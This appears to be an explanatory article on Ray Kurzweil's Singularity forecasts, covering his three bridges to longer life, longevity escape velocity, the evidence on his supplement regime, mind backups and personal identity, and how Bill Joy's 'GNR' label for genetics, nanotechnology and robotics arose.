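# Kurzweil's three bridges, the genetics, nanotechnology and robotics revolutions, and the history of Singularity forecasting

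## Kurzweil, exponential growth and the outline of his forecast

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, forecasts that three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) will lead to a "Singularity" around 2045, a transition in which people merge with artificial intelligence (AI) and their mental powers grow beyond anything they can now picture. He forecasts that people alive today could live long enough to benefit from these revolutions. Kurzweil also describes three "bridges", stages of medicine that are each meant to keep a person alive until the next one arrives. Readers often confuse the bridges with the revolutions because both schemes have three parts and end with very advanced machines.

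Kurzweil, who turned 78 in 2026, came to forecasting from engineering. He studied computer science and literature at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 1974 he founded a company that developed software to recognise printed text in any ordinary font. In 1976 he presented a machine that used this software to read books aloud to blind people. In the 1980s he went on to develop music synthesizers and start a speech-recognition business. He has said that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that inventors therefore have to predict when the technologies they depend on will be ready.

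Google hired him in 2012 to work on machine learning and language. According to the author's note in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, he was a Principal Researcher and "AI Visionary" there when the book came out in 2024. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, which covers a lecture he gave in 2025, reports that he had recently become chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded. In late 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* described him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company. He therefore has a professional interest in two of the industries whose success he predicts.

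Six of his books carry the forecast:

- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) is a history of AI with predictions, and includes essays by other researchers.
- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) extends trends in computing through the twenty-first century and dates human-level AI to 2029.
- *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), which he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, is a health guide organised around the three bridges.
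- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the fullest statement of the theory, with the three revolutions and the date of 2045.
- *Transcend* (2009), again with Grossman, is a practical programme for the first bridge.
- *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) brings the 2005 argument up to date and keeps its two main dates.

### Exponential growth, Moore's law and price-performance

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor, so it always takes the same time to double. Kurzweil likes to explain the difference with thirty steps, as in a transcript at the Computer History Museum (2013). Thirty linear steps (1, 2, 3 and so on) reach 30, while thirty doublings (2, 4, 8 and so on) reach 1,073,741,824, or roughly a billion. The count is only 1,024 after ten doublings and about a million after twenty, and the thirtieth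 doubling adds half of the final total.

In symbols, a quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every d years will after t years have grown to

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

This is finite for any finite t, so exponential growth never reaches infinity on any date, and Kurzweil does not claim that it will. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function is undefined (as in division by zero), and from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil writes that he uses it as a metaphor, because people cannot comprehend so large a change with their present intelligence.

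Kurzweil draws a lesson about forecasting from the same arithmetic. In the lecture that MIT News reported, he said that people think about linear growth and do not appreciate that progress is accelerating. If growth is exponential, anyone who expects the next ten years to bring only as much change as the last ten will greatly underestimate the change. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish whether d stays constant for a given technology, or for how long, and most of the disagreement over Kurzweil's dates is about that.

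Kurzweil's central example is computing. In 1965, the chip engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in the later, better-known version. This pattern, known as Moore's law, concerns only one kind of component. Kurzweil prefers a broader measure called price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Because this measure does not depend on what a computer is made of, he can apply it to machines built before the transistor existed.

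Kurzweil charts the price-performance of computing from 1939 to 2023, using the best machine available at each date, and says that approximate figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to the 1880s. He puts the recent doubling time at about sixteen months. He also writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was finishing the 2024 book as when the 2005 book came out. These figures agree, since a factor of 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings, which take 18 years at sixteen months each.

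The economist John Quiggin and Kurzweil disagree about how much the forecast depends on Moore's law. Quiggin's 2005 review, which he republished as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), treats Moore's law as the key to the whole argument. Kurzweil considers it only one case of the "law of accelerating returns", a wider pattern in which each advance in an information technology helps engineers make the next. If Quiggin is right, a lasting slowdown in chipmaking would undo the forecast. Kurzweil would instead expect another technology to replace the transistor, as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. The historical chart gives him some support because the trend continued through earlier changes of hardware, but it does not guarantee that another replacement will arrive in time.

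### Strong AI and nanotechnology

Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence that matches the full range of human intelligence. The philosopher John Searle used the same phrase for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Kurzweil's forecast concerns what machines can do, so it could come true whether or not Searle's claim is true. Kurzweil now often uses the more common term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined on the radio programme Science Friday as the point where "a computer can do anything a human can do."

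Kurzweil relies on the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, which a machine passes if its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. He holds that a machine could pass a properly strict version only if it had mastered human language and common sense. But a machine might hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to do much of what people do for a living, so a judgement on the 2029 forecast depends partly on whether one applies the definition or the test.

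"Nanotechnology" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it covers any engineering with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), including the fine coatings and drug-carrying particles that industry already makes. In the narrow sense, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made popular in the 1980s, it means building things molecule by molecule with machines that put each piece in its place. These machines, called molecular assemblers, are hypothetical. The broad kind can grow without bringing the narrow kind any closer, so sales of nanomaterials are weak evidence for Kurzweil's forecast.

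Kurzweil's forecast requires nanobots, tiny robots that work inside the body. In *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, an extract from his 2024 book, he concedes that some definitions already count certain biological molecules as nanobots. His would differ in that an AI could actively direct them to do varying tasks, such as repairing individual cells. He has not been consistent about their size. In 2004 he and Grossman wrote of robots as big as blood cells, but in his MIT lecture he spoke of robots the size of molecules. A red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across, thousands of times wider than a small molecule, so these would be very different machines to build.

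### The dates

In late 2026 his main forecasts stood as follows.

| Date | Forecast | What Kurzweil expects |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Strong AI | A computer can do anything a person can do and passes a strict Turing test |
| About 2032 | Longevity escape velocity | For each year that passes, medicine gives back at least a year of life expectancy |
| 2030s | Nanobots | Robots in the body repair cells and connect the brain to computers in the cloud |
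| 2045 | Singularity | People have merged with AI, and their intelligence has grown a millionfold or more |

Two of these dates have hardly changed. Kurzweil gave 2029 for human-level AI in his 1999 book, as Jefferson Public Radio (2025) notes, and has repeated it ever since. He first gave the 2045 date in 2005. His date for longevity escape velocity has changed more. In 2004 he and Grossman expected that within about a decade, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (Nautilus, 2024) reports the date in his 2024 book as 2030. In his 2025 lecture it was "roughly 2032", and *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) still put it at about 2032 in July 2026.

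On the podcast network TWiT, Kurzweil explained the idea with a calculation. A person who lives through a year today grows a year older but gets back about four months through medical progress, for a net loss of eight months. By 2032, he said, a diligent person would get back the full twelve. He expects people who look after their health to benefit first. Gefen reports that Kurzweil's claim concerns death from ageing, and that he accepts that accidents, violence and infections would still kill people. Gefen also points out that most of the research behind such hopes is still at the stage of cell studies, animal trials or preliminary work in humans.

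The four forecasts depend on one another. Kurzweil expects AI to speed up the search for drugs, which is his main reason for thinking that longevity escape velocity is near. He also expects AI to control the nanobots that would link the upper layers of the brain to remote computers. Kurzweil writes that the non-biological part of a person's mind would then provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological part. The non-biological part would keep growing exponentially until 2045. A long delay to strong AI would therefore probably delay the rest. Strong AI could also arrive on time without the later steps following, because making a robot that works inside a capillary requires more than a machine that reasons as well as a person.

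The last step also sets Kurzweil's Singularity apart from versions in which machines leave people behind. He regards AI as part of humanity. He told Fortune that people made these machines and that making them is "a way of us expanding who we are."

### Three bridges and three revolutions

The bridges describe how an individual alive now might survive until much better medicine exists. The revolutions are in fields of technology that would change manufacturing, computing and warfare as well as health. The two schemes overlap, but their numbering does not match.

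| Bridge | What it consists of | Matching revolution |
|---|---|---|
| One | Today's medicine: diet, exercise, supplements, medical tests | None |
| Two | Biotechnology | Genetics (G) |
| Three | Nanotechnology with AI | Nanotechnology (N) and robotics (R) |

Biotechnology is Kurzweil's second bridge, though people often call it the first because genetics comes first among the revolutions. In Time's *An Interview With Ray Kurzweil* (2010), he says that Bridge One is "what you can do right now" and that Bridge Two is the full flowering of the biotechnology revolution. Publishers Weekly's *Transcend*, a review of the book of the same name, describes the book as a "guide to Bridge One" and lists nine areas of advice, among them nutrition, exercise, relaxation and talking with one's doctor, none of which depends on new technology.

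Bridge Two matches the G revolution because Kurzweil uses "genetics" loosely, where "biotechnology" would have been more accurate. His genetics section in *The Singularity Is Near* has headings on gene therapy and RNA interference (a way of silencing genes), but also on cell therapies, heart disease, cancer and cloning.

In 2024 Kurzweil revised his scheme of bridges. The second bridge, which he places in the 2020s, now combines biotechnology with AI, so AI enters one stage earlier than in the versions he wrote with Grossman. He places the third bridge, medical nanobots, in the 2030s, and has added a fourth for the 2040s, a digital backup of the information in a person's brain.

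In his essay *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil names genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as the revolutions that will usher in the Singularity. "Robotics" is the most misleading of the three labels, because he uses it mainly for machine intelligence and treats the machine's body as secondary. The section on robotics in *The Singularity Is Near* is titled "Robotics: Strong AI", and most of its headings name methods of computing, such as expert systems and neural nets, or fields in which people already use AI, such as medicine and finance. Manufacturing and robotics share a single heading. A program with the full range of human intelligence would fulfil the robotics forecast even without a body, but nimble robots that could each do only one job would not, however many there were.

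## The three bridges to longer life

Kurzweil spoke of two bridges to longer life for several years before he and Grossman described three. In Zacks's *The Story of the 21st Century*, an interview that Technology Review published on 1 January 2000, he called keeping the body and brain healthy "the first bridge to immortality". The second, bioengineering, would lead to a revolution in nanotechnology and AI. His essay *Human Body Version 2.0* (2003) describes the same route. Nanotechnology became a bridge itself in Kurzweil and Grossman's *Fantastic Voyage* (2004). In *From Fantastic Voyage*, an extract from that book, they expect Bridge Two to stop and reverse ageing by letting doctors control and eventually change genes, regrow tissues and organs, and use drugs designed for exact tasks. Bridge Three could then allow people to live indefinitely.

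Kurzweil and Grossman explain their confidence with a comparison from Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing. A neglected house soon falls down, but one whose owner keeps repairing it can stand indefinitely. De Grey says the same is true of the body. Kurzweil and Grossman admit one difference, that biologists do not yet understand bodies as fully as builders understand houses.

Kurzweil also had personal reasons. In Brown's 2006 interview, *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality*, he says that his father died of heart disease when Kurzweil was 22, and that he expected to have inherited the same weakness. At 35 he learned that he had type 2 diabetes. Conventional treatment made it worse, he says, so he studied the research as an inventor would and brought his blood sugar back to normal with diet, exercise and supplements. He met Grossman, who ran a longevity clinic in Denver,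 at a conference in about 1999.

### The argument

The case for the bridges rests on four claims:

1. Bridge One delays death by enough years to matter.
2. Bridge Two arrives within those years.
3. The treatments of Bridge Two improve so quickly that they add at least a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year.
4. Bridge Three removes the limits that biotechnology leaves in place.

A person could accept some of these claims and reject others. They might think, for example, that biotechnology will eventually defeat ageing but that nobody now over 50 will live to see it. Kurzweil needs the first three claims to all come true on schedule, because he promises the benefit to people alive now. He told Brown that supplements and a better diet would not let anyone live five hundred years, but were meant to keep his own generation in good shape for another ten or fifteen years.

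The fourth claim concerns nanobots. In the 2003 essay, Kurzweil proposed that they could deliver nutrients, carry oxygen and move through the vessels under their own power, so that people could do without the heart, the lungs and most of the digestive system. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from *The Singularity is Nearer*, describes a more modest first use, in which nanobots monitor the blood and adjust its levels of hormones, nutrients and toxins. He expects them to overcome most disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s.

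### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey popularised the third claim in a 2004 paper under the name "escape velocity", a rocketry term for the speed at which an object leaves a planet without falling back. Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο*, an article on a Greek news site, explains that researchers would not have to solve every problem of ageing at once, because each advance would allow more time to develop the next.

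The arithmetic shows how soon the advances have to come. Let E₀ be a person's remaining life expectancy today, and let g be the number of years that medicine adds per calendar year. After t years, what remains is

E(t) = E₀ − (1 − g) × t.

With E₀ = 15 and g = 0.2, the person's remaining life expectancy falls by 0.8 years per year and reaches zero after 15/0.8 = 18.75 years. Without medical progress, it would reach zero after 15 years, so progress at this rate adds only 3.75 years. To stop the decline, g has to rise to 1 before remaining life expectancy reaches zero.

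The deadline is later if g rises gradually. If it rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 1, the average loss is 0.4 years per year, so a person with 15 years of expectancy could outlast a climb of up to 37.5 years. Kurzweil's own figures imply a much shorter climb. Business Today's *Could today's 40 year olds live forever?* reports that he estimated in 2026 that progress adds about five months of expectancy per year, and that it would add twelve by 2032. If the rise were steady, a person would lose only 1.75 years of expectancy before it began to grow. On those figures almost anyone in fair health would live long enough, so the disagreement is about whether the figures are right.

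This calculation simplifies how life expectancy works. Channel 24's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian news report, cites the US Social Security Administration's life table, in which a man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average and a man of 61 has 21.04. The table assumes no medical progress, yet remaining life expectancy falls by only 0.75 years over that year because the average at 61 excludes men who died at 60. A real test would have to separate this effect from medical progress.

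Life expectancy is also an average, so it guarantees nothing to an individual. If a population did not age and everyone in it had a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, remaining life expectancy would be about 100 years at every age. Yet nearly one person in ten would die within a decade, and half would die within 69 years. Kurzweil acknowledges this in Ta Nea's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, where he remarks that a ten-year-old may in theory have many decades ahead and still die tomorrow.

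People would also need access to the treatments. Kurzweil responds to worries about inequality by pointing to mobile phones, which only the rich could afford thirty years ago and billions of people now own. Ta Nea offers tuberculosis as a counterexample. Doctors have known for decades how to prevent and cure it, but it still kills more people than any other infectious disease, except during the three years when COVID-19 killed more. The comparison with phones holds only if price is the main obstacle. Tuberculosis patients also need clinics, diagnosis and months of supervised treatment, and therapies against ageing might require at least as much.

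### The moving date

Kurzweil has been forecasting this threshold for more than 25 years. He told Zacks that bioengineering would extend life spans by at least a year every year "within 10 years". In 2004 he and Grossman attributed a similar view to "many experts". He moved the date back in his July 2006 Scientific American article, *Reprogramming Biology*. Ta Nea reports that his forecast in March 2024 was 2029, and he has since changed it again.

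| When | Forecast | Implied date | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Within 10 years | About 2010 | 10 | Zacks |
| 2004 | Within a decade | About 2014 | 10 | Kurzweil and Grossman |
| July 2006 | Within 15 years | About 2021 | 15 | Scientific American |
| March 2024 | By 2029 | 2029 | 5 | Ta Nea |
| June 2024 | Around 2030, for the most diligent | 2030 | 6 | Kurzweil |
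| 2025 | Roughly 2032 | 2032 | 7 | His lecture at MIT |
| July 2026 | Around 2032 | 2032 | 6 | Gefen |

The first three forecast dates have passed without the event. In 2000 the forecast was for 2010, ten years away. By 2026 it had moved to 2032, still six years away. The dates for the later bridges have slipped too. In 2006 Kurzweil told Brown that Bridge Two would be fully developed in ten to fifteen years and that Bridge Three would follow in about twenty years, around 2026. He now expects Bridge Three in the 2030s.

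Unlike delays to most forecasts, these weaken the argument itself, because Bridge One has to keep people alive for longer each time. Someone who was 60 in 2000 would have been 70 in 2010, the first date, and will be 92 in 2032, the latest one, if still alive. Kurzweil, born in 1948, was 62 in 2010 and will be 84 in 2032.

The forecast also changed from being about "human life expectancy" in 2004 to being about "the most diligent and informed people" by 2024. The later version is more plausible, since people who look after themselves live longer on average, but it is much harder to check. Governments measure life expectancy for whole populations every year, but nobody compiles life tables for this group.

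Kurzweil's reason for the current date is partly new. In 2006 he relied on the falling price of reading DNA and on early gene therapies. He now relies on AI that could search millions of possible treatments and test them on simulated patients. The failure of his earlier forecast therefore does not refute the current one, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that the gains have started to accelerate.

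### Evidence for Bridge One

Much of Bridge One is ordinary advice about diet, exercise and regular medical tests, but its use of supplements is distinctive. VanZile's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, a profile in a supplement company's magazine, reports that Kurzweil took 250 supplements a day and tracked about 50 measures of his health. It also reports that he and Grossman recommended 400 to 800 units of vitamin E, when the official allowance was 22 to 33, and 100 to 250 micrograms of selenium, when the allowance was 55. They also recommended eight to ten glasses of alkaline water a day.

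Kurzweil justified the large doses by arguing that many people have genetic variations that stop vitamins from binding properly to enzymes, so they need very large amounts to get enough. As evidence that his programme worked, he told Brown that forty tests, including reaction time and memory, put his biological age at 38 when he was 40, and at 40 when he was 57. He conceded that the validity of such tests was open to dispute. The results also came from one man, with no comparison group, who had changed his diet, exercise and medication at the same time.

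Randomised trials give a better test, because they assign people to a supplement or a placebo by chance. Three large ones bear directly on his regime:

- SELECT, a trial in about 35,000 men, tested vitamin E at 400 units a day and selenium at 200 micrograms, both within Kurzweil and Grossman's ranges. Selenium did not prevent prostate cancer, and in 2011 the investigators reported 17 per cent more prostate cancers among men who took vitamin E alone than among men who took a placebo.
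- The Physicians' Health Study II gave more than 14,000 male doctors a daily multivitamin or a placebo for about eleven years. The multivitamin group had 8 per cent fewer cancers, but it did not have significantly fewer heart attacks, strokes or deaths.
- HOPE-2 gave folic acid and vitamins B6 and B12 to people with vascular disease or diabetes. The vitamins lowered homocysteine, a substance in the blood that doctors associate with heart disease, but they did not significantly reduce the combined number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

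HOPE-2 is most relevant to Kurzweil's reasoning. He told Brown that he had lowered his homocysteine from 11 to 5 and that all his blood levels were ideal, which he took as a sign that his programme was working. The trial shows that a treatment can improve a blood measure without preventing the disease associated with it.

Kurzweil objected that the earlier negative studies of vitamin E had used only alpha-tocopherol, which he said depletes the gamma form found naturally in food. He recommended a blend instead. His objection also applies to SELECT, which used alpha-tocopherol and so did not test his blend, but it gives no reason to believe that the blend lengthens life.

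Evidence that diet slows ageing in people is also limited. Newsbomb describes an analysis of CALERIE, a randomised trial in which people cut their calories for two years. One DNA-based marker suggested that they had aged about 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, but two other markers showed no significant improvement. The researchers did not conclude that the participants would live longer.

None of these trials tested the whole programme, and Bridge One does not depend on the pills alone. Kurzweil also recommends exercise, a healthy weight and treatment for high cholesterol, all of which can prevent early deaths. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim in *Fantastic Voyage* that readers could already slow each ageing process "to a crawl".

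### Life expectancy since 1990

If medicine were approaching escape velocity, gains in life expectancy should be getting larger. S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and his colleagues examined the record in a 2024 Nature Aging paper. As the physician Peter Attia explains, they used death rates by age and sex for 1990 to 2019 from the Human Mortality Database. The sample covered eight countries with some of the world's longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They used these rates to calculate period life expectancy at birth, which is how long a newborn would live on average if death rates stayed the same as in the year of birth.

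The team counted an increase in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year as "radical" life extension. Life expectancy in the United States rose at roughly that pace in the twentieth century, from about 47 years to about 78. They found that gains had mostly slowed since 1990. Channel 24 reports that life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by 6.5 years on average over the period, or about 0.22 years (less than three months) per year. Kurzweil's estimate that people already get back five months each year is nearly twice the gain in these populations, the longest-lived in the world.

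The slowdown occurred because much of the twentieth-century gain came from saving children and young adults. Saving a baby may add eighty years to a life, while saving an 85-year-old adds perhaps six, because another disease soon follows. Once most deaths occur in old age, each further year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates than the last. Olshansky had reached a similar result more than thirty years earlier, and he recalls in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that his first calculations had already made a life expectancy of 100 look implausible. The 2024 paper estimates that at best 15 per cent of females and 5 per cent of males in the longest-lived places will reach 100 this century, according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot.

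Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* presents the result as a sign that human longevity has reached a limit. That goes further than the data allow, because gains can slow without stopping. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing limits that demographers had proposed. Even this trend gives Kurzweil little support, because it was linear rather than exponential and a quarter of the rate he needs.

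Olshansky's team judged radical life extension implausible this century unless researchers find a way to slow biological ageing itself, which is what Kurzweil forecasts. Past death rates cannot rule out a treatment that nobody has used yet, but they are evidence against the idea that existing medicine was already rapidly approaching the threshold, at least up to 2019.

The two sides still disagreed in late 2026. Olshansky called longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography", according to Channel 24, although he expects research on ageing to keep people healthy for longer. The science writer Andrew Steele argues, according to Newsbomb, that a series of medical advances could each keep younger generations alive until the next advance arrives. Newsbomb adds that no clinical data support this as a prediction, and that nobody has yet shown that a treatment stops human ageing. Kurzweil and Grossman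 had expected that the means to stop and even reverse ageing would exist by about 2024.

Proving that a drug extends life would be slow in any case. Researchers have to compare treated people with similar untreated ones and count deaths from every cause, since a patient who avoids cancer may die of a stroke. They also have to wait to see whether people live the extra years, so a treatment that appeared in 2029 and was expected to add twenty years might need decades of follow-up.

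To get around this, Kurzweil proposes replacing human trials with simulated ones. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes him as expecting trials on "simulated humans" by 2030. In his 2024 book he concedes that a simulation might miss something important and pass a dangerous drug as safe, but he thinks its speed and the huge number of virtual patients will persuade people to accept it. Developers would have to check a simulator against real results before anyone could trust it, and those results do not yet exist for drugs that slow ageing. Biological markers might substitute for them, but the markers in CALERIE gave conflicting results.

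### The fourth bridge and personal identity

Escape velocity would not protect people from accidents, so even someone who never aged would probably die eventually. Kurzweil's answer is a fourth bridge, backing up the mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which connects the idea to his grief for his father, he calls a person a "mind file" and says "we have no backup". He expects that by the 2040s the digital extension of a person's brain will be powerful enough to model the biological part, so that the whole mind can be stored.

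Kurzweil foresees a practical problem in deciding whether people should be able to delete their own files. A criminal could trick or force them into doing so, but without that ability they would lose control of their most private data. He is optimistic about safeguards, citing those that have protected nuclear weapons.

Whether the restored mind would be the same person is a harder problem, which Kurzweil himself raised in 2000. He asked Zacks to imagine that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a new Ray Kurzweil, who arrives in the morning to announce that the old body is no longer necessary. Kurzweil said he would wish the new Ray well but would still be there in his old body. He had not worked out how a person could move from one body to the other. In the 2024 book he calls the question of identity philosophical rather than scientific, and leaves it open.

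His example gives a strong argument against counting a backup as survival. Once the copy wakes up, there are two people with the same memories, and they begin to have different experiences. Because they are two people, the copy is not the original. If the original then dies, the copy does not change, so it is hard to see how that death could turn the copy into him. On this view, a backup would not help the original survive, though it would comfort his family.

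One reply is that a person is a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter. Kurzweil defends this view in *The Singularity Is Near* by observing that the body constantly replaces its material while the person carries on. If so, a restored file could continue a life. But several copies could run at once, each with an equal claim to be the original. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, accept this and conclude that strict identity matters less than people think, provided that someone carries on the original person's memories and character.

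A gradual merger seems to avoid the problem, because a second person never wakes up. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, does not accept this solution. In a passage that Fortune reprinted in November 2026, she warns that after enough changes the person who remains may be someone else, and that people who enhance themselves could end their own lives without knowing it. Her objection is to the amount of change, so it is separate from the copying argument, which depends on there being more than one mind. Kurzweil has to answer both, since his plan enlarges the mind first and copies it afterwards. Asking the restored mind would not show whether the person had survived, because it would remember the earlier life and could sincerely claim to be the same person either way.

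## How genetics, nanotechnology and robotics entered his forecasts

Kurzweil's first book of forecasts was mostly about computers. He added nanotechnology and the merging of people with machines in 1999, but did not organize a book around genetics, nanotechnology and robotics until 2005. By then Bill Joy, a well-known computer engineer, had already grouped those three fields together as dangers.

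### The books of 1990 and 1999

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* came out in 1990, although Kurzweil says he wrote it in the mid-1980s. He forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion before the end of the century, that telephones would translate as people spoke, and that a machine would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. His later date of 2029 falls early in that range.

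He deliberately left one of the dangers of genetics out of the book. In 2005 he wrote that in the 1980s he had already feared that people with fairly ordinary equipment could turn bacteria and viruses into new diseases, but had kept quiet so as not to give anyone the idea. Critics then faulted him for ignoring the harm technology can do. This is his own account, fifteen years later, but it explains why he set out to cover both benefits and dangers in 1999.

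Kurzweil ends *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with scenarios for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the earlier ones, he measures progress largely by how much computing power $1,000 buys. In 2019 it buys roughly the processing power of one human brain, and in 2029 that of about a thousand. By 2099 people have merged with machines, with no clear line between them. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that scientists would be able to scan a person's brain and re-create its workings in a computer by 2029, and that this would be routine by 2040. His fourth bridge, the backup of the mind, is a later version of the same forecast, now due in the 2040s.

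*The age of spiritual machines* (Kurzweil, 1999) presents nanotechnology as a way to build better bodies. After a chapter on new brains, Kurzweil describes making things atom by atom, as Drexler had proposed, and warns that machines able to copy themselves might not stop. He also discusses the danger of engineered diseases. The book therefore covers all three fields, but it is about machine intelligence. The Library of Congress catalogued it under two subjects, artificial intelligence and computers.

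### Joy's essay and the letters GNR

Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In September 1998 he and Kurzweil spoke at a technology conference at Lake Tahoe. They met in the hotel bar, where Kurzweil was continuing an argument with John Searle about whether a machine could be conscious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until he heard someone he respected argue that they were near. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of the 1999 book, and Joy felt sure Kurzweil was understating the dangers. Even Kurzweil, a famous optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance" of getting through, which did not reassure Joy.

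Joy also read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace people as stronger species displace weaker ones. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy had doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon, but he changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy then thought that the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Nobody had built an assembler when that period ended in 2020.

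Joy's main argument was that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could let a small group cause a catastrophe that had once taken a state, because they would require only knowledge. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and secret knowledge, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He also wrote that the products of the new technologies could copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

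In 2005 Kurzweil estimated how quickly runaway nanobots could consume all living things as raw material. He assumed that living things contain 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that each nanobot would need 10⁶, so the nanobots would have to make about 10³⁹ copies. That takes about 130 doublings (2¹³⁰ ≈ 10³⁹). At 100 seconds per doubling, an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, they would finish in about three and a half hours.

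The first of these figures is much too high. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. Correcting the figure removes only about 15 doublings, or 25 minutes. The copying time matters far more, and it is a guess about a machine that does not exist. Kurzweil thought that a real outbreak would take weeks to circle the globe, since machines that small could not travel fast.

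Joy appears to have been the first to use the abbreviation GNR in print. He set it beside NBC, the usual abbreviation for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and probably modelled it on that. The Register (2000) repeated it on 17 March, just after the April issue of Wired came out with his essay. Around the same time, a reader on a futurists' mailing list credited Joy with the term in a post titled *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, but wrote it as NGR. That October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that Joy "aggregates" the three fields "under the label 'GNR'". Kurzweil is unlikely to have written this if he had coined the term himself.

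The abbreviation GNR seems to be Joy's, but Kurzweil did not necessarily take the idea from him. In 2005 Kurzweil pointed out that he had presented all three technologies in his 1999 book, and that Joy's alarm began there. Joy partly confirms this. He already knew about genetic engineering and had read Drexler in the 1980s, but the prospect of intelligent robots in the near future was new to him, and Kurzweil's forecast of it alarmed him.

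The term "robotics" also fits Joy's views better than Kurzweil's. Joy feared robots as a new species that could make improved copies of itself. Kurzweil treats a machine's body as secondary, so he would have been less likely to choose the term on his own.

### Three overlapping revolutions

Chapter 5 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is titled "GNR: Three Overlapping Revolutions". Kurzweil spends about 20 pages on genetics, 33 on nanotechnology and 40 on robotics, and returns to their dangers in chapter 8.

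| | Genetics | Nanotechnology | Robotics (strong AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he treats as information | The genome | The arrangement of atoms in an object | Intelligence |
| Expected date | Under way, peaking in the 2010s | About 2025 | About 2029 |
| Help for the other fields | Cells as working examples of molecular machines | Faster computers and detailed brain scans | Solutions to design problems |
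| New danger | Engineered viruses | Self-copying nanobots | Machines hostile to people |
| Main defence | Antiviral drugs, later nanobots | Defensive nanobots, later strong AI | None that is certain |

If medicine and manufacturing both become ways of processing information, Kurzweil can apply his law of accelerating returns to them as well as to computers. He describes the genome as a program of about 800 million bytes, because it has about three billion pairs of DNA letters and each pair, which can be one of four, takes two bits to record. He expects nanotechnology to build objects from coded instructions, as biology builds bodies, so that a tabletop factory could turn a file into a product.

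Kurzweil's description shows why computing helps biology, but it does not show that biology will advance as fast as computing. A short program can be very hard to understand, and knowing every letter of a genome does not tell a doctor what will happen when one of them changes. Researchers also have to test drugs in living bodies, and better computers do not make those bodies respond faster.

He calls the fields "overlapping" because they run at the same time and help one another. He sees good arguments for either nanotechnology or strong AI coming first. A machine smarter than people could solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could supply the computers that strong AI needs, and nanobots could scan a working brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before strong AI. He now expects strong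 AI first, still in 2029, and medical nanobots in the 2030s.

The reversal matters for his plan of defence, in which each revolution protects people from the dangers of the one before. In 2005 he expected nanobots to end the threat from engineered viruses during the 2020s. If the nanobots come a decade late, people will have to rely on ordinary medicine against that threat for another decade. The plan also doesn't cover the dangers of strong AI, because no later revolution follows to control it.

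Kurzweil calls strong AI the most powerful of the three because he thinks sufficient intelligence can overcome any obstacle. A machine with no body, for example, would find a way to get one. His forecast does not require a claim this strong. Intelligence helps with problems that have a solution, but it cannot change the laws of physics, and experiments take time to run even for a brilliant scientist.

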